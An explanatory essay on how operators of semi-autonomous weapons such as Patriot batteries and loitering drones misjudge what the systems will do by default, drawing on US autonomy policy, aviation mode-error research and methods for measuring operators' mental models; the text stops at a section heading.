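# Operator misunderstanding of autonomy in semi-autonomous weapon systems

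## What a semi-autonomous weapon does without its operator

A semi-autonomous weapon system carries out part of an attack by itself but leaves the choice of target to a person. Examples include guided missiles that steer themselves to an aircraft the pilot has selected, and many small attack drones that fly the last stretch to their target unaided. The operator needs to know what the weapon will do next, and especially its default behaviour, which is what it will do if the operator does nothing more. Some weapons hold fire until a person acts, others fire unless a person acts, and a few can be set to do either.

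Operators sometimes misunderstand a weapon's autonomy, meaning that they wrongly predict what it will do without further input. The weapon may then kill friendly crews or civilians when the operator expected it to wait, or leave a ship or base undefended when the operator expected it to act. After an accident, either mistake is easy to confuse with more familiar ones, such as trusting a machine too much or taking a friendly aircraft for an enemy one.

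### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single attack on a target and has roughly eight steps. A sensor detects a radar echo, a source of heat or a shape in a video picture. A person or a computer then classifies the object as a jet, a ballistic missile or a lorry, and identifies it as friendly, hostile or neutral. For aircraft, identification often relies on identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends an electronic query and listens for a coded reply. Selection is the choice of that object as the target, and authorisation is permission to attack it. The missile or drone is then fired and guided onto the target. It may be possible to abort the attack at any point before impact.

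The table shows who takes each step in three kinds of weapon. "Machine" means the weapon can take the step without a person acting at that moment.

| Step | Missile that locks on after launch | Patriot air-defence battery | Drone with automatic terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew's sensors, then the missile's seeker | Machine | Operator, through the drone's camera |
| Classify | Crew | Machine | Operator, with software help in some types |
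| Identify | Crew | Machine, with checks by the operator | Operator |
| Select | Crew, by where and when it fires | Operator or machine, depending on mode | Operator |
| Authorise | Crew or commander | Operator for each target, or in advance by choice of mode | Operator or commander |
| Fire | Crew | Operator or machine, depending on mode | Operator commits the drone to its dive |
| Guide | Machine | Machine | Machine, in the final dive |
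| Abort | Nobody, unless the missile has a data link | Operator, if quick enough | Operator, while the link holds |

A lock-on-after-launch missile leaves the launcher before its seeker has found a target. It flies to a region of space, switches the seeker on and homes in on what is there. The crew has "selected" a target only in the sense that it aimed and timed the shot so that nothing else should be in that region. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09, still classifies such a missile as semi-autonomous if its use relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen target. If another aircraft strays into the region, the missile may well attack it.

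What a drone does without input from its operator can change during the flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target and explodes, could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Operators controlled the drone until its final dive, so without their input it would not attack before the dive but would carry out the attack once the dive began. The drones that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 worked similarly. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could correct their course without a radio signal and detonate on impact.

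A Patriot battery, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, can carry out nearly every step of an engagement itself. Its radar finds and tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them, ranks them by threat and works out when to shoot. The crew's role depends on which mode the battery is set to. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

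### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no international forum has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American terms, three of which are in the directive, are used well beyond the Pentagon.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits that definition.

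An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does not need its operator's consent to engage a target, but it is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

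Under these definitions, the Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator keeps control of target selection. Because the weapon may time the shot, it can fire some time after the operator has selected a target, without further approval, and still count as semi-autonomous. Operators who think "semi-autonomous" means that the weapon fires only when they pull the trigger have therefore misunderstood the term.

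The definitions also differ in that an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has chosen. A weapon may therefore be able to do more by itself than it is intended to do. Just Security discusses the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which usually means a supervisor who can step in while the machine runs the mission. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive explained that the operator must make the final call once the drone has found a potential target. A soldier who had read only the marketing could believe that the drone will attack if the operator does nothing, when by the chief executive's account it will not.

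In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but one change of setting makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon with the same radar, missiles and crew. The directive's approval rules class a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, whichever is in use, because it can select targets itself in one of them. This classification is a sound basis for deciding who must review the weapon, but an operator cannot use it to predict what the battery will do in the next ten seconds.

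Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from special review. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel, such as missiles. An article in War on the Rocks defends the exemption, arguing that such systems have existed for decades and that ordinary review makes them safe enough. That may be right about the engineering, but the exemption means that some of the weapons most likely to fire when their operators do nothing do not get the extra scrutiny.

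### The order to revise the directive

These definitions may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives under the department's new name, still showed the text of 25 January 2023. No report of a replacement had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, but the 2023 definitions remain the latest public ones.

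The memorandum gives some indication of where policy is heading. It calls for AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires unless somebody stops it could meet that definition. Bloomberg has reported a similar shift in targeting doctrine, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. An operator would then be supervising a system that acts by default instead of waiting for a human to start it.

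Official descriptions of the current policy are not always clear. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase normally describes a weapon that needs a person's consent for each attack. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows weapons that need no such consent.

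Other proposals would widen the policy's scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If either proposal were adopted, staff officers who never operate a launcher would also become operators and would need to understand what their software does by default.

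### Four things an operator can get wrong

A weapon's default behaviour depends on its state and on the rules that link that state to what it does. An operator can be wrong about either, and each mistake can lead them to expect the weapon to act when it will not, or not to act when it will. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

An operator may be wrong about which mode the system is in. Suppose a Patriot crew takes over a battery at a change of shift and believes it is in semi-automatic mode, but the previous crew left it in automatic. An unknown aircraft appears, the operator decides to study it for another few seconds, and the battery fires. This is a mode error, because waiting would have been right in the mode the operator assumed. If the crew instead believes the battery is in automatic mode when it is in semi-automatic, they leave an incoming missile to the computer,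 and the battery doesn't fire because nobody knows they have to authorise it.

An operator who knows which mode a weapon is in can still misunderstand what that mode does. For example, an operator could mark a vehicle on a screen, thinking that this only adds it to a list for later approval, when marking actually selects it as a target and the computer will fire once the geometry is suitable. With a different weapon, the operator might mark the vehicle and move on to other work, unaware that a second confirmation is required, and the vehicle would drive away.

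Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched against a specific formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The directive's definition of a target group does not settle whether the drones should now hunt for the individual tanks. The software will either hunt for them or not, and the officer who launched the swarm may have expected the opposite.

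An operator can understand a mode perfectly while the communications link works and still not know what the weapon will do when the link fails. Suppose the video from a drone freezes as it dives. The operator may assume that the drone will break off, when it has a selected target and will go on to strike. Or the operator may count on the strike, when the drone's lost-link behaviour, the response its makers programmed for a communications failure, is to climb away and circle. Under a Department of Defense rule, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A lost link does not by itself breach those limits, so a drone still chasing the vehicle its operator chose can strike without breaking the rule. An operator who remembered the rule might still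 reasonably expect any drone to break off when the link fails.

The last mistake is about which functions are working. For example, a battery's IFF equipment fails, and the only warning is a small symbol at the edge of a crowded display. The operator knows that the battery is in automatic mode and that it spares aircraft that answer its query correctly, so he isn't alarmed when a friendly jet approaches. But the battery is no longer receiving answers, so it fires on the jet. The same mistake can also hide a failure to fire, as when a crew counts on an interception that cannot happen because a launcher has dropped off the network.

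Unintended shots get more attention than failures to fire, both in policy and in the press. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders did not intend to attack. But it defines failure more broadly, as any inability of the system to perform as intended, including through "faulty human-machine interaction". That definition also covers a missile that is never launched because the crew thought the computer would fire it.

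### Belief, trust, reliance and automation bias

If a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot units did in 2003, and the operator had not touched the controls, there would be at least five possible explanations.

In one case, the operator misunderstood the battery's autonomy, thinking it was in semi-automatic mode and would wait. In another, the operator knew that it would fire but over-trusted it, considering the computer a better judge than any human, and let it proceed. Trust is a willingness to depend on the machine, and a person can have it with or without being able to predict what the machine will do.

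In a third story, the display labelled the aircraft an incoming missile, and the operator accepted the label instead of checking the flight plan within reach, which would have shown otherwise. Psychologists call this automation bias. The operator may also have been looking elsewhere, which is inattention. Or the operator may have checked everything, concluded in good faith that the aircraft was hostile, and wanted the battery to fire. In that case the operator misidentified the target but understood the weapon correctly.

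All five operators showed the same reliance, which is observable behaviour. Each left the machine alone, so a log of button presses would look identical in every case. They would have differed in their responses to a prediction probe, a question put a few seconds before launch about what the battery would do if nobody touched the controls. Only the operator with the mistaken belief would have answered that it would wait. The distracted operator might have needed to glance at the screen first. These differences matter in practice because better software for recognising aircraft might have helped the operator who trusted too much or the one who accepted the label, but it would not have corrected the belief that the battery was in another mode.

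The categories overlap. An operator who trusts a system may stop checking its mode and so form a false belief about it. An operator who is not paying attention when a colleague changes a setting can also end up with one.

An operator who overestimates how accurately the computer recognises aircraft may also wrongly predict that the battery will not fire at a friendly jet. If that counted as misunderstanding autonomy, so would every overestimate of accuracy, and the term would lose its use. The two errors can be separated by asking the operator whether the battery will fire by itself once the display shows that the jet has been classified as a hostile missile. An operator who answers yes understands the battery's autonomy, even if they badly misjudge its accuracy. Few accident inquiries ask the question this precisely, and a witness who says "I didn't think it would shoot" could mean that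 they didn't expect the computer to misidentify the aircraft or that they didn't expect the battery to fire by itself.

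## How mistaken beliefs about autonomy form

During an engagement, operators predict what a weapon will do from a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works built from training, displays and experience. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) write that an operator needs both facts about the present, such as the mode and the state of the launchers, and rules for predicting from those facts what the system will do. The display supplies the facts, but the operator must already know the rules. In a complex system, the operator's knowledge of these rules is never complete, because the system can behave in more ways than anyone could learn. Moses and Shamo add that repeated use can mix wrong beliefs in with what the operator learned in training.

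Gaps in an operator's understanding of a machine cause problems when the missing detail determines what the machine does next. Other gaps can be harmless. For example, a driver can predict what a car will do without knowing how the gearbox works.

### How exceptions drop out of memory

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to explain why experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the Boeing 737's autopilot. Four of its modes had 44 rules between them for when they armed, engaged or disengaged, and Javaux estimated that a pilot would need to remember more than a hundred rules for the whole autopilot, perhaps two hundred. He suggested that pilots remember a shortened version of each rule, which leaves out conditions that are almost always true when they use it.

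For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch makes the aircraft fly level, unless the autopilot is already following the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots seldom want to level off at that point, so the exception rarely matters. Javaux reports that pilots who do try to level off then press the switch repeatedly, without success.

The same process can lead a pilot to expect an automatic action that will not happen. After an abandoned landing, the 737's autopilot normally climbs to a set altitude and levels off. It levels off only if the climb began more than 1,000 feet below that altitude and the tail trim is suitable. If either condition is not met, the aircraft keeps climbing. Both are nearly always met, and some pilots don't know about them.

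Javaux also proposed that people notice a pattern across many rules and apply it to rules that don't fit. Both ideas match the gaps that instructors and researchers had seen, but Javaux knew about those gaps before he developed his explanation. He also used interviews with instructors, instead of flight recordings, to estimate how often each condition held, and he called this method inaccurate.

### Being wrong about the mode

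An operator can remember every rule correctly and still apply the wrong one. The psychologist Donald Norman described these mode errors in the early 1980s, when a familiar example was a text editor in which the same key could type a letter or carry out a command. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in a different descent mode, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit the ground and 87 people died. On Norman's account, such a crew may understand both modes but be wrong about which one is active.

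Norman's editor changed mode when its user pressed a key. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots whose autopilots also changed mode by themselves. They wrote about mode awareness, meaning knowledge of which mode the system is in, and automation surprises, in which the system does something its operator did not expect. If they are right, an operator's true belief can become false without the operator touching anything. In experiments covered in a later section, they also found that some pilots did not know the rules.

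An operator's belief about a system may become wrong well before the system does anything that surprises them. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a small invented machine that has one more mode than its user knows about. The machine enters the unknown mode at the second input, but its output matches the user's expectations until the fourth. Similarly, a battery that someone has switched to automatic may look exactly like one in semi-automatic for hours if no hostile track appears.

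### Supervising instead of operating

Both of these accounts would apply to anyone using a complicated machine. Other researchers have argued that supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches an automated system and steps in when needed, makes false beliefs more likely. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, applied much of this work to air defence.

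In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the classic statement of the problem, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can, then leave a person to handle the rest and check that the machine is working. That person must know what correct behaviour looks like, but automation removes much of the practice through which people learn it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand. If she was right, false beliefs should be most common among operators who have only ever supervised the automation, and should concern the unusual situations they are there to handle.

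Hawley and colleagues add that the tasks left to the operator may not fit together, in which case the operator has little basis for a good model of the system. A Patriot operator needs to know how work is divided between person and computer in each of two modes, and which mode the system is in.

Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. When a machine does the moment-to-moment work, operators are out of the control loop and tend to notice abnormal events late and take longer to step in. Their understanding of the current situation is out of date, even though they might explain the battery's rules correctly in a classroom.

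John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not simply more of it. Their theory bears on belief indirectly, because an operator who trusts the battery completely has little reason to check its mode, so a false belief about the mode can last longer. But the training they recommend, as Hawley and colleagues summarise it, covers how reliable the automation is, why it fails and in which circumstances. A soldier could learn all of that and still not know whether the battery needs an order before it fires. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, quote an Army description of soldiers as "100% reliant" on Patriot. This is evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show what those soldiers expected the battery to do.

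### A battery with eight states

A hypothetical battery, far simpler than any real one, shows how operators can keep believing a false rule through years of use. Its mode is semi-automatic or automatic, its launcher is on standby or ready, and its radar shows either no track or a hostile one. It fires without an order only when the mode is automatic, the launcher is ready, and the radar shows a hostile track. The last two columns show how well two simple beliefs match the battery's behavior in each state.

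| Mode | Launcher | Track | Without an order, the battery | "It never fires without an order" | "In automatic, it fires at anything hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | None | Holds fire | Right | Right |
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Hostile | Holds fire | Right | Right |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | None | Holds fire | Right | Right |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Hostile | Holds fire | Right | Right |
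| Automatic | Standby | None | Holds fire | Right | Right |
| Automatic | Standby | Hostile | Holds fire | Right | Wrong |
| Automatic | Ready | None | Holds fire | Right | Right |
| Automatic | Ready | Hostile | Fires | Wrong | Right |

Each belief is correct in seven of the eight states. An operator who holds the first belief will be surprised by a shot. An operator who holds the second has forgotten about the launcher and may leave an incoming missile to a battery that will not fire.

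Suppose the battery is in automatic, with its launcher on standby and a hostile track on the screen. An officer orders the launcher to ready as a precaution, and the battery fires. An operator who thinks the battery never fires without an order would not expect this, because to them readying the launcher only saves time if someone later decides to shoot. An order to ready the launchers also preceded one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. According to Cummings and colleagues, a Patriot crew in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to stop a shot, but an operator who believes the battery needs permission to fire will not know that they have to intervene.

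Practice may not correct the belief. If the eighth state has a 2% chance of appearing in each drill, and the drills are independent, an operator has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it in 50 drills. That chance is still 13% after 100 drills and doesn't fall below 5% until the 149th.

Treating drills as independent understates how many operators never see the state, because units tend to repeat their scenarios. Suppose that half the units use drills with a 4% chance of showing the state, while the other half use drills that never show it. The average chance per drill is still 2%, but 56% of operators will not have seen the state after 50 drills. An instructor can show it to them in a single drill by setting it up on purpose.

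### Where the false rules come from

Operators can form mistaken beliefs about a system's autonomy when it works for a long time without contradicting them. This is most likely among operators who never learned the correct rule, and rote training can produce many of them. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, concluded in 2014 that many pilots understand autopilot modes poorly, partly because training stresses "button pushing" over accurate mental models, as quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020).

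Javaux describes how pilots can form a mistaken belief about automation from practising abandoned take-offs in the 737. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the system that controls engine power. Below 64 knots the system stays connected, and if the pilot lets go of the levers, it pushes them forward again. Pilots usually practise the manoeuvre at high speed, where it is most dangerous. The system always disconnects at that speed, so they don't learn from the practice that it stays connected below 64 knots.

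Reading the manual might not have helped, because when Javaux tried to write down the autopilot's rules, he found the airline's operations manual incomplete, inconsistent and in places wrong. He needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions to finish.

Names and advertising may also mislead, as with the drone that Anduril marketed as having an "operator on the loop". Official definitions vary too. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen points out that an autonomous weapon under the American definition may let an operator override it, whereas NATO defines autonomy as functioning "without outside intervention". An officer used to NATO's wording might plausibly conclude that nobody can stop an American weapon described as autonomous, but Schraagen does not test whether the definitions change what operators expect. The evidence that wording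 causes mistaken beliefs is much weaker than the evidence that rote training does.

One flaw in the Airbus A320 shows how hidden mode changes, software updates and experience with another version can each create a false belief. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes what happened when pilots descended steeply towards a runway. As Airbus recommended, they had set the autopilot's target altitude to the height they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing, which was above them. If they then extended the flaps too early, the aircraft's maximum permitted speed fell below its actual speed. This triggered a protective function that replaced the descent mode with one that headed for the target altitude, so the aircraft began to climb.

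This happened several times in airline service. The pilots had given no command to climb, and the protection activated so rarely that many would never have encountered it. Airbus responded by offering airlines a new version in which the autopilot stayed in the descent mode and descended less steeply. It made that behaviour standard on the larger A330 and A340.

The new version was safer, but pilots who had correctly learned how one version behaved would be wrong about the other, even though the two had much the same cockpit. Small revisions can have this effect too. Javaux found that the airspeed at which one of the 737's automatic mode changes occurred depended on the software version. Similarly, a weapon crew that returns from leave to an updated battery could mispredict what it will do, because their years of experience were with the old version.

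When another person changes a setting, the operator may not know about it and may have no reason to check. This can happen at a change of shift, or when a commander switches the mode from another console. Hawley and colleagues observe that automation tends to reduce how often team members interact. That would give them fewer chances to hear about a changed setting in passing, but this is an inference that the Army researchers did not measure.

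### Searching for the dangerous state by computer

Anyone can find the troublesome state in the eight-state battery by reading down a table, but real systems have far too many states for that. Computer scientists have adapted model checking, which tests every state that a simplified design can reach, to look for cases where a machine's behavior differs from what its operator expects.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a way to find where an operator's mental model could differ from the machine's actual behavior. The analyst writes down the machine as a set of states and rules for moving between them, then does the same for a plausible mental model. A program feeds both the same events in every possible order and prints the sequence of events that led to each disagreement.

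An operator's mental model of the invented battery might consist of one rule, that the battery holds fire until it receives an order. If the battery starts in semi-automatic mode, with the launcher on standby and no track, it fires once all three have changed, and the changes can happen in six orders. In four of these, the last change is a crew member switching to automatic or readying the launcher, so a warning that appears only when a new track arrives would miss all four.

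Rushby's own example was the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Its pilot can set a rate of climb and arm a function called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off at a chosen height. As the aircraft approaches that height, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode and disarms the capture. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot resumes climbing with no height at which to stop. In a NASA simulator study, a captain cleared to 5,000 feet made the adjustment a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and it levelled off at about 5,500.

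Rushby supposed that a pilot would expect the capture, once armed, to stay armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that violated this expectation. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by inspecting a specification by hand, and had proposed a repair. When Rushby tested the repair, the program found that choosing to hold the present altitude would now disarm the capture. After he corrected that, it found that a second press of the arming button seemed to cancel the levelling-off but did not. After one more change, the model of the pilot's expectations and the model of the autopilot agreed in all seven states that the program could reach. Rushby did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one, so the exercise demonstrates the method but does not certify the aircraft.

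Bredereke and Lankenau describe a related approach developed by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who draw separate diagrams of the machine and the user's model, combine them, and search for combined states that signal confusion, such as one in which the user's model has the machine in the wrong mode. Degani and Heymann also check whether the display gives the user enough information to predict what will happen. If it does not, training cannot make the predictions reliable. They have also proposed a way to generate the display and the matching part of the manual automatically.

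All this depends on first knowing the operator's model, and Rushby accepts that there is no direct way to get at it. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting one from an individual "notoriously difficult and expensive", because people keep learning and forgetting, and use only part of what they know for any given task. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe a similar difficulty across the whole field. Engineers can model a machine because they designed it, but a model of a person has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to formalise.

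Asking experts is not a safe way to decide what operators need to know. Crow and colleagues report a study in which seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated how important it was for pilots to know each condition in 268 mode changes on the A340. The experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. The method, which relied on remembering difficult cases, was also liable to miss problems like the A320's unexpected climb.

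Rushby answers that a designer does not need any particular pilot's model. To find designs that invite error, it is enough to test a model that a sensible person might form from the training material. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he goes further and argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". This answer is convincing for design purposes. If a battery fires in a state where an ordinary reading of its manual implies that it will wait, somebody should change the battery or the manual, even if the mismatch has not yet surprised an operator. But the computer test cannot show how many operators hold the false belief or whether a particular operator held it at the time of an accident, so somebody still has to question the operators.

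### False belief or momentary lapse?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still think that false rules are a minor problem. On this view, operators mostly know how their systems work, and are surprised because they miss a change on the display or forget a setting while busy with something else.

Mode confusion can occur even when the operator understands the system correctly. Bredereke and Lankenau list four causes, and only two concern what the person understands. These are wrong knowledge of the system and a wrong judgement about which parts of that knowledge matter for safety. The other two are failing to observe an event and making a slip while using a correct model, such as forgetting the current mode. Bredereke and Lankenau also think that a heavy workload probably contributed to the Strasbourg crash. In the MD-88, no captain could have noticed a mode change in a tenth of a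 second, however well he knew the rules.

Other evidence is harder to explain as forgetting. A pilot who had briefly forgotten that the 737 was following the landing beam would probably remember after the altitude-hold switch had failed once or twice, so pressing it repeatedly suggests that the pilot doesn't know about the exception. Javaux also found that some pilots were entirely unaware of certain mode changes, so they could not have forgotten them. The MD-88 captain's remark also suggests a gap in knowledge, though less strongly. The capture had armed and then disarmed itself, but he took the overshoot to mean that it had never armed.

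The evidence above does not show which cause is more common. Bredereke and Lankenau classified causes without counting cases, and Javaux relied on interviews and informal observation.

A lapse of attention can also leave an operator with a false belief, but unlike a belief based on a mistaken rule, it goes away when the operator sees the facts clearly. For example, two operators might both expect the eight-state battery to wait when it is about to fire. One thinks that it never fires without an order. The other knows the correct rule but hasn't noticed that the battery is in automatic. If someone stops the exercise, points out the mode, the launcher and the track, and asks what will happen if nobody does anything, the inattentive operator will say that the battery is going to fire, while the one with the false rule will still say that it will wait.

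Changing the conditions should also help distinguish lapses from false rules. Errors caused by lapses should rise with workload and fall when the display shows the mode more prominently, while a false rule should produce the same error even when workload is low and the display is perfect. Rushby added to his model a pilot who sometimes misremembered whether the capture was armed, and then a light that showed the true setting. The light corrected the forgetting before each action, but it did not solve the problem of the arming button that failed to cancel the levelling-off, because a pilot can read the light correctly and still be wrong about what the button does.

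A question can remind the operator of a rule, so one correct answer does not prove that the operator would have remembered it unprompted. Repeating the question on another day, with the same facts in a different scenario, would help show whether a wrong answer reflected a stable belief or a momentary mistake. The question is much less useful after an accident, because by then the operator has learned what the battery does.

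## How to measure what an operator believes

Researchers can ask operators what they expect a weapon to do, but the answers can depend on the timing and wording of the question and on what is on the screen. Other methods infer the belief from data that are easier to collect, such as trust scores or logs of button presses, but most of these methods measure something other than what the operator expects the weapon to do.

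### Freezing a simulation

The best-known way of questioning operators during a task is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues describe how a computer stops a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays, and the operator then answers questions about the situation at that instant. In a Patriot simulation, the questions might cover how many aircraft are on the screen, which is the greatest threat and what mode the battery is in. Researchers then check the answers against the true state of the simulation.

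SAGAT's questions usually cover all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, so they can include what will happen next. But the method doesn't require a question about what the weapon will do by default. A crew could score very well on aircraft positions even if every member was wrong about the weapon's mode. Experts choose the questions, so a false belief they didn't think of won't show up in the score.

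Blanking the screen also affects what the answers mean. With the screen blank, the question tests what operators remember, which helps show whether they have noticed a mode change. But an operator who can't recall the mode might have been able to read it off the display in a second. Leaving the display on is better for finding false rules, for the reasons given in the previous section.

In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask operators questions while the task continues and the displays stay on. They record how long each answer takes and whether it is right. Operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the scores partly reflect workload.

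*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which combines 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, found more evidence for SAGAT than for any other measure. One of those reviews, by Endsley, examined 152 studies in which researchers had expected awareness to differ between two conditions. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. But all the evidence offered for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, and a critic has warned that the way they filtered results could exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. The figures also concern awareness in general, so they don't show that any particular question about a weapon's default behaviour works.

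### Asking for a prediction

A prediction probe is a direct question about what the system will do, and small changes in its wording matter. An operator who plans to stop the shot can truthfully answer no to "Will the battery fire?", even if they expect it to fire otherwise. Asking "Will the battery fire in the next 30 seconds if nobody does anything?" removes that ambiguity. A separate question can establish whether the operator wants it to fire.

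Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use similar tests. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts a system's output for a given case, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes the case to get a different output. Counterfactual simulation can catch operators who predicted the right output for the wrong reason.

For example, suppose the eight-state battery from the previous section is in automatic mode, with its launcher on standby and a hostile track on the screen. It will hold fire. An operator who believes that the battery never fires without an order will predict this correctly. If the researcher then asks what single change would make it fire, that operator will say "an order". The right answer is readying the launcher. An operator who thinks that automatic mode fires at anything hostile will say that no change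 is needed.

Predictions should also cover cases the operator has not seen before, so that remembering examples is not enough. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people this way in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. Each person saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how the algorithm worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

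In one experiment, people accurately predicted the behavior of some very complex algorithms, including ones built on large language models, when the algorithm followed a single concept, the concept was familiar, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. When any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance, even for some simple algorithms that counted words. The accuracy figures do not apply to weapon crews, who have training and manuals that the participants lacked. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that operators can predict a weapon's behavior just because its rules are short.

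### Explanations, ratings and concept maps

Asking operators to explain the system in their own words can reveal beliefs the questioner did not anticipate. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones changed their behaviour by themselves. In one, a drone mistook a ball for a person and started tracking it. Each student described what they thought was happening, and 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

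The researchers attributed this to too much information on the screen and redesigned the screen. The students may have had no false beliefs about drones. Explanations are also hard to score. Some operators can describe a battery's modes fluently but still predict its behavior wrongly, while others predict it correctly but can't state the rule. Omissions are particularly hard to interpret, because operators may leave out a condition they don't know or one they consider too obvious to mention.

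Asking people to rate statements about their own understanding is quicker. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) describes experiments in which people watched autonomous vehicles at work and rated statements about how well they understood what was happening and why. They gave ratings before and after an automated assistant explained the vehicles' behaviour, so the researchers could track changes in understanding. The weakness of this method is that people who are confidently wrong will rate themselves highly.

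Statements about the machine avoid this problem because they are either true or false. An operator might be asked whether "the drone will break off its attack if the link fails" is true of a particular type of drone. McGuinness's *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* describes a test for military personnel in command exercises that combines true-or-false statements with a confidence rating for each answer.

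Concept-similarity maps are a less direct measure of belief. Operators rate how closely related pairs of concepts are, such as "automatic mode" and "launch", and a program draws a network linking the closest ones. Researchers then compare it with an expert's network. The number of ratings rises from 45 for ten concepts to 190 for twenty. A map may show that a trainee organises the subject differently from an instructor, but a link between two concepts doesn't show how the trainee thinks they are related. Someone who believes that automatic mode launches by itself and someone who believes that it launches only after an order could both rate the two concepts as closely related.

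### Trust questionnaires

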